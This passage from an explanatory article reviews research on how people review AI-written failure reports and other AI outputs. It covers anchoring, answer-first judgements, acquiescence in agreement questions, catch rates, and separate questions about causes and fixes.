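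The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than waiting half a minute with the photograph. Earlier tests of the answer-first order are also inconclusive. Fogliato and colleagues mention two that used lay participants. Green and Chen found a marginal gain in accuracy when people made their own prediction first, and a previous study by Fogliato found no anchoring and no difference in performance.

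Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that asks its engineers which review screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. When the suggestion was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the complete answer, which needed both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Their score rose from 2 to 11 per cent correct.

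### A first answer before a long written one

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used material much closer to a failure report. Over several weeks, they gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and adjusted the slider. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement.

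GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were right on about 74 per cent after doing their research, so on average they did no better than GPT-4. Where GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and again after they researched it. It rose less than where GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. Several participants explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI, and took this as support for its answer. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because it was usually right.

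All participants gave a first answer, so the experiment can't show whether doing so weakened GPT-4's influence. It does show that a first answer alone is not enough protection. These participants had little to base it on, since they were not experts and began their research only after reading GPT-4's argument. They were like an engineer in the export example who guesses a cause, reads the report and then opens the log. An engineer who writes down a cause after reading the log has much more evidence to check a wrong report against. If a company has time for only one of the two, the results suggest letting reviewers see the evidence before the machine's text rather than asking them for an early guess, although nobody in this experiment tried that order.

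### When the first answer becomes the anchor

One objection to asking for a judgement first is that it replaces one anchor with another. The 1974 multiplication experiment showed that people's estimates can stay too close to their own unfinished calculations. A written diagnosis with the engineer's name on it might be an even stronger anchor.

The radiologists' behaviour gives the objection some weight. Those who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and those 70 were about 5 per cent of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. But only about half of the findings the AI flagged were in the answer key, so a radiologist had good reason to hesitate before adding one and wasn't necessarily being stubborn.

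The opposite kind of disagreement, in which a radiologist reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, is more telling. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that each of these radiologists reported about 94 such findings, of which at most 16 were in the answer key. By that key, the AI was right to leave out more than four fifths of them. Yet the eight radiologists together withdrew only 18 of roughly 770, about 2 per cent. They added a finding at the AI's suggestion in about 10 per cent of possible cases, although its advice was much less reliable there. They may have thought it safer to report too much than too little. The answer key was also a majority vote on images chosen for being difficult, so some of the findings the AI left out may have been real, whether or not the radiologists withdrew them. Still, this pattern is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of the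 AI's record.

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, a randomized trial by Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, tested the objection directly. The researchers asked 108 computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, to review a paper they had invented, whose main result was an animated graph. Half of the reviewers saw the working animation, in which the new method improved a score by 0.4 points. The other half saw a version frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was 0.02. After the second group had submitted their review scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise.

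Nobody was to blame for the fault, so reviewers had no reason to penalize the paper's authors for it. Both groups had also seen the same paper by the end. If reviewers anchor on their own first scores, the revised scores should stay below those of the group that saw the working graph all along.

| Average score | First score, frozen graph | Revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
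| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group. Reviewers closed the whole gap in their scores for the quality of the evaluation, which the graph affected most directly, but the evidence on the overall score is weaker. Liu and colleagues measured the difference as the chance that a randomly chosen score from the comparison group would be higher than one from the other group, with 50 per cent meaning no difference. This chance was 59 per cent for the first overall scores and 50 per cent for the revised ones, but the margin of error on the second figure runs from 40 to 61 per cent. The trial therefore can't rule out that the overall scores remained as far apart as they were at the start.

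Revision was also easy in the trial, because the reviewers received clear proof that they had judged a broken graph and could change their scores without admitting an error. An engineer who has blamed the retry loop and then reads that the file was too large has only a rival opinion to go on, and accepting it means admitting a mistake. The trial is good evidence that people can revise a first judgement when new facts settle the matter. The radiologists' reluctance suggests that people revise less readily when a machine gives a verdict without explaining it.

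Even if reviewers do cling to their first answers, anchoring on their own answer does less harm than anchoring on the machine's. An engineer who sticks to their own wrong cause visibly disagrees with the report, so a colleague can look into it, whereas nobody has a reason to investigate when an engineer adopts the machine's wrong cause. A blind judgement is therefore useful even when it doesn't improve the reviewer's final verdict, provided that someone has time to settle the disagreements. It would probably also help if engineers wrote down the log lines behind their first judgement, so that they could later compare them with the evidence in the report instead of defending a conclusion.

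### The order of reports within a batch

A reviewer who checks many reports also forms an opinion of the system, and that opinion depends on which reports come first. Suppose the AI system is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random. An engineer's first ten reports then have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of all being correct, and about a 26 per cent chance of including two or more wrong ones. Two engineers who start on the same day with the same system can therefore form different opinions of it, with one reasonably concluding that it is nearly infallible and the other that it is error-prone.

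After a run of correct reports, an engineer has reason to check less, so the next wrong report is more likely to get through. Early failures encourage closer checking, which risks more false alarms and ignoring correct reports. If people give every report equal weight, these early impressions should fade with experience. But if they give the first few reports more weight, their early impression becomes an anchor that a long record of good or bad work will not fully correct.

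The experiments on X-rays and meals were not designed to compare these sequences. Fogliato and colleagues shuffled the images separately for each radiologist so that no single sequence could distort the comparison. They found that the two groups differed by less than 10 points in how often they called the AI useful for the first five images, but by as much as 30 points for the last five. The order of steps within each item may therefore also affect what reviewers come to think of the system, although the gap could have grown for other reasons.

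The simplest precaution for a company is to avoid putting all the easy reports first and, where urgency allows, to give each reviewer a different random order. A short practice round with both correct and faulty reports would also make reviewers' first impressions depend less on chance. It should cover several kinds of failure, because a system that is reliable about network errors may be poor at memory problems, and a single general opinion of it would then be wrong for both.

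### What a blind judgement costs in practice

The language-learning company Duolingo used the answer-first order to annotate short texts in 11 languages. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe et al., 2026) describes how annotators judged what a sentence reveals about its speaker, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian, and saw a language model's output only after making their own initial judgement. The researchers chose this order because of earlier evidence that suggestions influence annotators. They did not compare it with showing the output from the start.

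The relabelling was practical only on a small scale. For most labels, annotators relabelled about 3,000 of the roughly 195,000 texts in the original collection. The researchers picked roughly two texts on which the model and the old label disagreed for every one on which they agreed. One annotator handled each language, and a senior expert checked random samples and selected disagreements. For routine production, Duolingo now has language models assign the labels using the guidelines from this project, which takes about three hours instead of the two weeks it took people.

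The project also shows that blind judgements can be wrong. In the relabelled sample, the old labels, which people had assigned by hand, often missed about half of the texts that deserved a given label. The sample deliberately over-represented disputed texts, so the share missed in the whole collection was probably lower. The new judgements were not completely independent of machines, since the annotators followed guidelines that experts had written with help from GPT-4o. A reviewer who hasn't seen a model's answer for a particular text can still have learned from a model what to look for.

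Reviewers sometimes redo the whole task without being asked. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to look for errors in 82 student answers that an AI system had already marked, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and one said, "You still had to read everything".

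These graders did the full work of judging the answers themselves, but their judgement wasn't blind because the AI's marks were printed with the answers. Three of the four groups reported feeling biased. Covering the marks would have taken almost no effort and made the same work more valuable. With 15 seconds per answer, though, full regrading was impossible whether or not the graders saw the marks first, so they considered checking only selected answers, such as those with zero or full marks and those where a student had narrowly failed. That would concentrate the effort but miss confident errors in ordinary-looking answers.

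Two groups who sketched better screens on paper left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the task. They wanted to discourage people from regrading everything. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the sketches improved accuracy. Removing the buttons would also make it impossible to calculate a catch rate, which requires a verdict on each answer.

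In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written reports on two real test failures to six practitioners at Westermo, a network equipment company. The practitioners thought a report could usefully start with the root cause in a meeting, where people want the result, but they preferred to start with the evidence when investigating failures in the test framework. They valued the quoted log entries because they could use them to find the relevant place before deciding whether to accept the stated cause, and sometimes even when they rejected it.

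They also warned that a plausible wrong conclusion could still influence where they searched after they had put the report aside. If the AI system labels part of a log normal, one of them said, "then you might not even think about looking there". These are the opinions of six people, and the study did not measure whether either layout helped them find the true cause. But moving the root cause down the page would not remove this influence, because the same system also selects which log entries count as evidence.

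The practitioners asked for direct links to the logs, and for time windows instead of single timestamps. They wanted these for convenience, but both would also help when the log entries quoted in a report favour the wrong cause. In the export case, the report might quote only the memory warnings from the minutes before the crash. A link to a somewhat earlier point in the full log would also show the engineer the software change.

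## Why a general agreement question can hide errors

Every review ends with a question to the engineer, often a general one such as "Do you agree with this report?", because the same question fits every report and gives managers a single number to track. But an engineer with good reason to doubt the stated cause can still answer yes, because people tend to say yes to questions in general, a faulty report usually contains true claims alongside the false one, and saying no tends to mean more work.

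### The habit of saying yes

Survey researchers often ask people whether they agree with a statement, but they have long worried about acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what the statement says. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) cite more than five decades of research on this bias as a possible reason to prefer item-specific questions, whose answer options describe the subject itself. For example, an item-specific question asks how good your health is, with answers from "excellent" to "poor", instead of asking whether you agree that your health is excellent. Someone who answers without thinking then can't simply say "yes".

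The habit of saying yes does the most damage when the statement is false. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* covers 60 articles on what leads people to hold false beliefs. Of the 28 studies that asked about a false or conspiratorial statement, 27 used an agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false question. If yes means believing the rumour, the survey counts everyone who says yes out of habit as a believer and can overestimate how many people believe it. Asking reviewers whether they agree with a faulty failure report carries the same risk, because saying yes out of habit endorses the mistake.

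Suppose an engineer who judged every report on its merits would catch 5 of 10 wrong reports and wrongly flag 9 of 90 correct ones. Now suppose the same engineer says yes out of habit to one report in five. The engineer would then be expected to catch 4 wrong reports and wrongly flag about 7 correct ones. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate both drop by a fifth, but the agreement rate rises only from 86 to 89 per cent, so to a manager the engineer seems slightly less strict than before.

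Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between question formats comes from acquiescence. In *Much ado about acquiescence*, Lelkes and Weiss (2015) describe rewording the answer options as an often proposed solution. The American National Election Study, a large survey of US voters, had recently adopted it. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes how Olson and her colleagues compared an agree–disagree scale with one that ran from "Completely" to "Not at all". The gap between the two formats was largest on questions that drew negative answers. The researchers attributed that gap to the scales themselves, since the second one offered four degrees of yes and only one no. So if a company rewords its review question and agreement falls, less acquiescence may explain only part of the fall.

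Survey questions often ask about opinions or about the respondents themselves, whereas an engineer reviewing a text can check the answer against a log. An engineer who has found the retry loop probably won't say yes out of habit. One who has skimmed the log, seen memory warnings, and formed no firm view of their cause is more likely to.

### One answer for several claims

The export report contains three claims: the export crashed, the file was too large, and doubling the memory will fix the problem. Each claim can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations, but the agreement prompt allows only yes or no. One engineer may answer yes because the export did crash and did run out of memory. Another may answer yes because more memory will at least keep the export running tonight. Neither has said that the file caused the crash, but the company will have a record that two engineers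 confirmed the report.

A review of error labels for an AI benchmark shows how much an overall answer can hide. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models apply and combine rules, such as criminal laws with exceptions and a university's travel expense policy. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, classified the mistakes in 320 of the models' answers. One human reviewer then checked 64 of these classifications with Astra's labels in view. The reviewer gave an overall verdict on each (full agreement, partial agreement, disagreement or uncertainty) and answered narrower questions about it.

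| Result of the human review | Classifications (of 64) | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict: disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Overall verdict: full agreement | 46 | 71.9 |
| Same main classification as Astra | 54 | 84.4 |
| Same view as Astra on whether the answer contains a definite error | 57 | 89.1 |

The reviewer never chose "disagreement" as an overall verdict, even though in 7 of the 64 cases the reviewer and Astra gave opposite answers to the most basic question, whether the model had definitely made a mistake. Eighteen of the overall verdicts were "partial agreement", a category that covered anything from a missing secondary error to a different main classification. If the only options had been yes and no, the reviewer would have had to record those 18 cases as one or the other, and readers of the results could not have identified them.

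A general question can also make agreement about an error look like disagreement. Among 13 answers that involved modified rules, the reviewer always agreed with Astra about whether there was a definite error, but fully accepted only 8 of the classifications. If the reviewer had answered only a general question, the other 5 might have looked like disputes over whether the models had made mistakes at all. Similarly, if an engineer answers no because the proposed fix is too expensive, the company may start searching for another cause even though the stated one was correct. Separate questions about the cause and the fix would avoid this.

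### When objecting takes more work

Wu and colleagues required reviewers who did not fully agree to cite the relevant passage and rule or fact, explain the discrepancy and suggest a correction before finishing. Many review screens similarly require more work to object than to agree. In the export case, answering yes might close the ticket, while answering no opens an empty box labelled "actual cause". An engineer who suspects that the file size isn't the cause, but hasn't found the retry loop, then has to choose between spending another half hour in the log and clicking yes.

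Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work in a randomized experiment. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure described as extracted by an AI system, such as the company's 2020 emissions in one of three standard categories, and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which were wrong and how. Experts had already established the right answers.

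The experiment varied three features of the task, each with two versions, giving eight conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to the conditions and measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

| Feature | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to object | Flag the figure, or flag it and enter the correct one | With the extra step: fewer objections, more errors accepted, fewer false alarms |
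| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10 per cent | No meaningful difference |

Having to enter the correct figure made people less willing to object, even though it was often only a few cells away in the on-screen table. Everyone received £1.95 for the task, so they earned nothing extra for this step. Finding the real cause of a software failure takes far more work than copying a number, so the effect on an engineer could well be larger. But an engineer who will have to deal with the next crash also has more reason to make the effort.

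Oddly, people who had to enter a correction were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 per cent compared with 66. As in the study by Shi and colleagues, a gain on the right suggestions can hide a loss on the wrong ones. There were four wrong suggestions and three right ones, so if the catch rate fell by 3 points, for example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by about 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2. One table may have contributed a lot to such a fall in false alarms. The suggestion for BlackBerry was correct, but people had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21 per cent got it right. When most people wrongly reject an item, anything that discourages objections will improve the score on it. The accuracy difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes to AI and time spent,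 but the drop in objections remained.

Asking reviewers to explain their objections reduces false alarms, and a colleague can do more with "retry loop after the software change" than with a bare no. But if the purpose of the review is to catch errors, an unexplained doubt is still useful. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the suggestions are correct and another correct those that the first group flags. In the export case, the engineer could answer no without naming another cause, and a colleague with more time could look for it.

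### What the participants caught and missed

The catch rate in this experiment depended heavily on the kind of error. People caught 82 per cent of the figures the researchers had garbled, for example by swapping two digits, and about 77 per cent of those that were in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the figures that broke one of the rules for a valid answer, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

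The wrong cause in the export report most resembles that last kind of error. An engineer can check the file size in the report against the log in seconds, and it may match exactly. To see that the file size doesn't explain the crash, the engineer has to understand how the export works. If the results carry over to prose, a general question will prompt many corrections to numbers and dates but few to explanations. This is an extrapolation, because participants judged single figures and never had to follow an argument.

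People spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long when they answered correctly as when they didn't. So the time an engineer spends on a report is probably a poor indicator of whether the verdict on it is right.

People who began with three wrong suggestions treated the next seven much as others did, which bears on the worry that a lucky or unlucky start will colour a reviewer's opinion of the system. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged each table afresh, or may have arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to change. Some may also have missed the errors in the first three tables and so had little reason to think badly of the AI, unlike an engineer who doubles the memory on an AI's advice and sees the export crash again the next night.

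The bonus had no meaningful effect either, but it was small and nine out of ten people would not get it, so this is weak evidence against paying for accuracy. Participants may also have already been trying as hard as they could, in which case money could not have helped them understand the rules better.

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a six-question survey on AI and automation. Those with more negative views flagged more suggestions. They raised more false alarms but missed fewer errors, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so other differences between participants could explain this result. In their 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues wrote of "dangerous overreliance" among people who favoured automation. In the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data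 Science Review* in April 2026, they say only that these participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often, a description that fits the evidence better.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions influenced people's answers. It is good evidence that people object less often when objecting takes work, but because it used the same question throughout, it doesn't show that a different wording would have caught more errors.

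### Noticing an error and acting on it

Reviewers can also notice that something is wrong without acting on it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked reviewers for their agreement and for a separate decision, so the results show how the two can differ. The EduPanel AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

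The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with false ones that differed from the originals by at least two points. After they discarded cases that the experts could not have settled from the video alone, 26 planted errors remained. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors. Their false-alarm rate, on AI scores close to the reference answer, was 10 per cent. They caught 29 per cent of errors two points off, 41 per cent of those three points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. Even when the AI score was at the opposite end of the scale from the original, they missed nearly half of the errors. They were somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51 per cent) than undeserved criticism (40 per cent).

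The conditions were fairly favourable for catching errors. The experts had been warned, had made their own blind judgements to compare with the AI's, and were shown errors chosen because the video could expose them. But they were judging matters of degree, on which they often disagreed with each other, whereas a wrong cause in a failure report is less open to interpretation. One researcher set the reference answers, partly using the AI's comments, but setting them in other ways hardly changed how well the agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores.

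The experts agreed much less with the planted errors (2.73 on average) than with the correct scores (3.85), but they changed their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct score (17 per cent of ratings) as after seeing a planted error (21 per cent). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without changing their own rating. The 17 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with another in the paper. Those changes reportedly occurred on only 19 per cent of the correct scores, which would mean that about nine in ten experts revised their rating on each score where any change occurred.

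When the AI's rating is a planted error, experts are usually right to leave their own rating alone. An expert who gave a video a 4 and then sees the AI's false 1 should keep the 4. The experts' own scores stood unless they changed them, so they could safely disagree with the AI and do nothing.

In most reviews of AI text, the AI's version stands unless the reviewer rejects it. If an engineer privately rates the export report 2 out of 5 but doesn't reject it, the company still doubles the memory. A survey of opinions would count the error as caught, but the consequences are the same as if the engineer had missed it. A company therefore needs to know which answers will stop the fix, and it has to decide what a 3 means. In the video study a 3 did not count as a catch, but on a failure report it might come from an engineer who has a serious doubt about the cause.

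### What 24 confirmations out of 24 prove

A model may still make mistakes when reviewers raise no objections. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used a language model to help prepare an answer key for information from 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For each item, the model compared one human answer and two AI-generated ones with the protocol and decided on a final version. Two experts then checked samples of these decisions. They confirmed 35 of the 40 in which the model had reported the least confidence, and all 24 in a random sample of the rest.

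Suppose that the two experts catch every error and never raise a false alarm. If a share *e* of the model's decisions is wrong, the chance of 24 confirmations in a row is (1 − *e*)²⁴. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

Even with perfect reviewers, 24 confirmations out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7 per cent because the sample is so small.

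Suppose that the experts together catch only a share *c* of the errors. They then object to a share *c* × *e* of all decisions, and the 24 confirmations limit this product to 11.7 per cent. The upper bound for the error rate *e* is therefore 0.117 / *c*. If the experts catch 44 per cent of the errors, the bound is 26.7 per cent. At that error rate, a sample of 24 would contain about six errors on average, and the experts could still have confirmed every decision.

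The 44 per cent catch rate comes from the video study and is used here only as an illustration. Nobody measured the catch rate of these two reviewers, and checking an item against a document is a very different task from scoring a teaching video. Two reviewers should also catch more errors than one would. If each caught 44 per cent and they missed errors independently, together they would catch about 69 per cent, and the upper bound would be 17.1 per cent. But both were checking the same model's decisions, so the same plausible mistake could easily have got past both.

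At the video experts' false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, reviewers would accept even 24 correct decisions without an objection only about 8 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 24). The two reviewers raised no objections, so they were probably less inclined to object than the video experts, perhaps because their task was clearer. People who rarely object to correct answers may also object less often to wrong ones.

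A single catch rate also hides the errors that nobody in the group would notice. In one of the teaching videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts, working without the AI, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake. If reviewers never catch some kind of error, their approval of thousands of outputs is no evidence that such errors are absent. The same would be true of retry loops if none of a company's engineers knew how the export program handles a failed step.

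Babaeipour and colleagues estimated from their two confirmation rates that the answer key was about as accurate as one made entirely by people working independently of each other. They may be right, but that conclusion depends on how often the reviewers would have noticed a wrong decision, and only a test with known errors could measure that.

Wu and colleagues were more careful with their 64 reviewed classifications. They state that the results measure agreement between a human reviewer and the model's labels, not the accuracy of the labels or agreement between people working independently. They add that the reviewer could see the labels, and that the sample does not show how common errors are in general because they deliberately included many wrong answers. These limits matter most where agreement looks perfect, as in one of the benchmark's five categories, where the reviewer agreed with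 all 12 of Astra's classifications. By the same calculation, even if the reviewer never missed a mistake, Astra's error rate in that category could be as high as 22 per cent.

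## Writing separate questions about the cause and the fix

A yes to "Do you agree with this report?" covers the symptom, the cause and the fix at once. A company that wants to ask specific questions instead has to divide the report based on where AI-written diagnoses usually go wrong. Several research teams have scored causes and fixes separately and found diagnoses that were wrong about one and right about the other.

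### A correct symptom and a wrong cause

For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports of failures at five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, then asked language models to work out the cause and the fix from a summary of what was left. Engineers often describe a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence people noticed and B is the underlying fault. The models tended to repeat A, which was usually already in the summary, and miss B.

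In July 2022, customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. A model's answer attributed the failure to the upload function and a possible problem with "the backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a change Google had made to the settings of a load balancer, a system that spreads traffic across servers. The answer correctly stated that uploads had failed, and it shared enough words with the engineers' account to score well on automatic measures of similarity. A person who skims a report for familiar facts could also overrate such an answer.

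Tran and colleagues also checked three models' answers for 125 incidents by hand. They judged 99 of the 375 causes and 97 of the 375 fixes correct, or about 26 per cent of each. Only 7 of the 99 correct causes matched the engineers' account precisely, and most of the others lacked detail. The models declined to name a cause only 16 times. These rates are a poor guide to a system that can read the logs, since the models had only a short summary to work from, and newer models have since replaced all three. The comparison between causes and fixes is more useful. The models were almost equally good at causes, with 32 to 34 correct out of 125, but their correct fixes ranged from 20 to 49, so knowing a model's accuracy on causes would have helped little in predicting its accuracy on fixes.

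A failure can also start in one place and appear in another. In *GALA*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that triggers an alert because it responds slowly while waiting for another service that is overloaded. They call a fault the root cause if addressing it resolves the incident. By that definition, if the export still crashes after the company doubles the memory, a memory shortage was not the root cause.

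### How researchers score the parts

In *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (2022), Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues tested whether Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, could explain Python's error messages to beginners. Codex wrote 81 explanations of nine hard-to-read messages. Two researchers with teaching experience answered seven yes-or-no questions about each explanation.

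| Question | Yes (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Is the text intelligible? | 88 |
| Does it contain unnecessary content? | 32 |
| Does it contain an explanation of the error message? | 84 |
| Does it contain a correct explanation? | 48 |
| Does it contain steps to fix the error? | 70 |
| Does it contain correct steps? | 33 |
| Is it more useful to a beginner than the original message? | 54 |

The raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

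For the message "can't assign to function call", raters judged the explanation correct 83 per cent of the time but the fix only 28 per cent of the time. Codex sometimes gave no fix, but the counts imply that at least 5 of the 18 ratings combined a correct explanation with a wrong fix. For "unexpected EOF while parsing", which Python prints when a program ends too early, raters found a correct explanation 11 per cent of the time and a correct fix 22 per cent of the time, so some of the fixes must have been correct without a correct explanation.

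Raters answered the question about overall usefulness more favourably than either question about correctness. For the message "invalid token", they judged Codex's text an improvement in 78 per cent of ratings but found a correct explanation in only 50 per cent. The raters weren't necessarily careless, because a text can improve on a cryptic message without being right. But anyone who saw only the overall verdicts would have overestimated how often the raters found the explanations correct.

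Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, asked eight models to explain the bugs in 57 student programs and suggest fixes. Raters who knew the actual bug judged whether each explanation identified it correctly, whether it avoided mentioning bugs that did not exist or did not matter, and whether a beginner could understand it. The raters also answered three similar questions about the fixes.

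GPT-4o, the best of the models, explained the actual bug correctly in 98 per cent of cases but avoided mentioning false or irrelevant ones in only 44 per cent. Its fixes covered the necessary changes in 93 per cent of cases and avoided unnecessary ones in 42 per cent. Only 39 per cent of its answers passed all six questions. If a failure report blamed both the retry loop and the file size, an engineer could truthfully say that it named the real cause, and the company might still buy more memory. The two raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 on the 88 answers they both scored. They then discussed their differences and divided the remaining answers between them.

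In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) also asked about the steps between the cause and the failure. Twelve people with a software background judged 24 AI-written explanations of failed tests while they could see a short description of the true cause.

| What the explanation had to do | Ratings that passed it (per cent) | Explanations on which all 12 agreed (of 24) |
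|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem correctly | 91 | 10 |
| Give a coherent chain from cause to failure | 78 | 4 |
| Offer concrete next steps | 90 | 9 |
| Be brief | 58 | 0 |

The explanation of how the cause led to the failure was weaker than the description of the problem or the next steps. The export report has no such explanation. An engineer who asked how a large file used up the memory would have to check how memory use changed during the run, and would find the repeated step.

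Porbeck and colleagues also had models try to repair the bugs using AI-written explanations. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89 per cent of repairs based on explanations scoring in the top quarter passed the test that had originally failed, compared with 34 per cent for the bottom quarter and 50 per cent with no explanation. A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none, but easy bugs probably also lead to both better explanations and better repairs. The same model scored the explanations and wrote the repairs, which makes the link harder to interpret. Scores for the cause, the chain and the next steps were more closely related to successful repairs than scores for readability or brevity were.

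Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, asked for a single verdict instead. Two annotators judged each of 1,756 explanations that AI systems had written for their own repairs. They could see the developer's repair and could answer "unsure". A third annotator joined the discussion when either was unsure or the two disagreed. The annotators judged 1,217 explanations (69 per cent) incorrect, with a kappa of 0.78. The systems used GPT-4o and the older CodeLlama 13B, so current models may do much better.

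A single verdict doesn't show whether the cause or the fix was wrong. One of the explanations pointed to the right part of a program but blamed a step that was working properly, when the actual problem was a missing check for an empty value. Its repair passed every available test but was still wrong. Answers to separate questions would have shown that the system had found the right place but misunderstood the fault. Similarly, a successful export the night after the company doubles the memory would not prove that the fix had worked.

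### Scores that an engineer lowered

Raters can agree on a score that is too generous. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an assistant that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. The assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could read live logs and measurements. The researchers deliberately caused ten failures, and two raters independently scored the assistant's reports on three questions. A practising engineer at the company where the researchers tested the assistant then settled the final scores.

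| Question | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stated cause name the specific fault, such as the exact setting that was wrong? | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Does evidence cited in the report support every factual claim about the cause? | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Are the recommended fixes concrete enough to carry out as written? | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The raters had agreed on 25 of the 30 scores, or 83.3 per cent, but their kappa was only 0.36. About 85 per cent of their scores were "fully met", and two people who each gave that score so often at random would agree about 74 per cent of the time. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

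(0.833 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.36

Another measure, designed for such lopsided scores, gave 0.81. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean that the raters often disagreed.

The engineer settled the five disagreements and also lowered four scores where both raters had chosen "fully met" (although the paper's table marks five). One recommended fix was to check the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, but nothing in the evidence involved Vault. Another gave a command that looked for a software image in Amazon's registry, but the image came from Docker Hub. In a third, the report identified the failing component but missed its reference to a configuration file, and the recommended fix left out the corresponding check.

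This was one engineer's judgement of ten reports, and parts of it could be mistaken. But the wrong registry is a plain factual error that two raters missed while looking directly at the fix. A more precise definition of "concrete" would not have helped them catch it, because they needed to know where the image came from.

Six engineers at the company also discussed some of the reports in interviews. All six used the diagnosis to form a first idea of what had happened, but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". That attitude would be risky with the export report, where the diagnosis is wrong and the fix follows from it. The scores give only weak support for trusting the diagnoses more than the fixes. Of the 10 reports, 8 fully met the standard for the cause and 7 for the fix, though both "not met" scores were for fixes.

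In the other studies, too, neither the cause nor the fix was consistently the weaker part. Codex was worse at fixes than at explanations, but GPT-4.1 got more fixes than causes right in the cloud incidents (49 compared with 34). Engineers should therefore check both, even if the last system they used was reliable about one of them.

### A checklist for the export failure

Most raters in these studies could compare the AI's answer with a known one. An engineer reviewing a new failure has no known answer, so "Is the stated cause correct?" would be little better than asking whether they agree with the AI about the cause. Questions about facts the engineer can look up are more useful.

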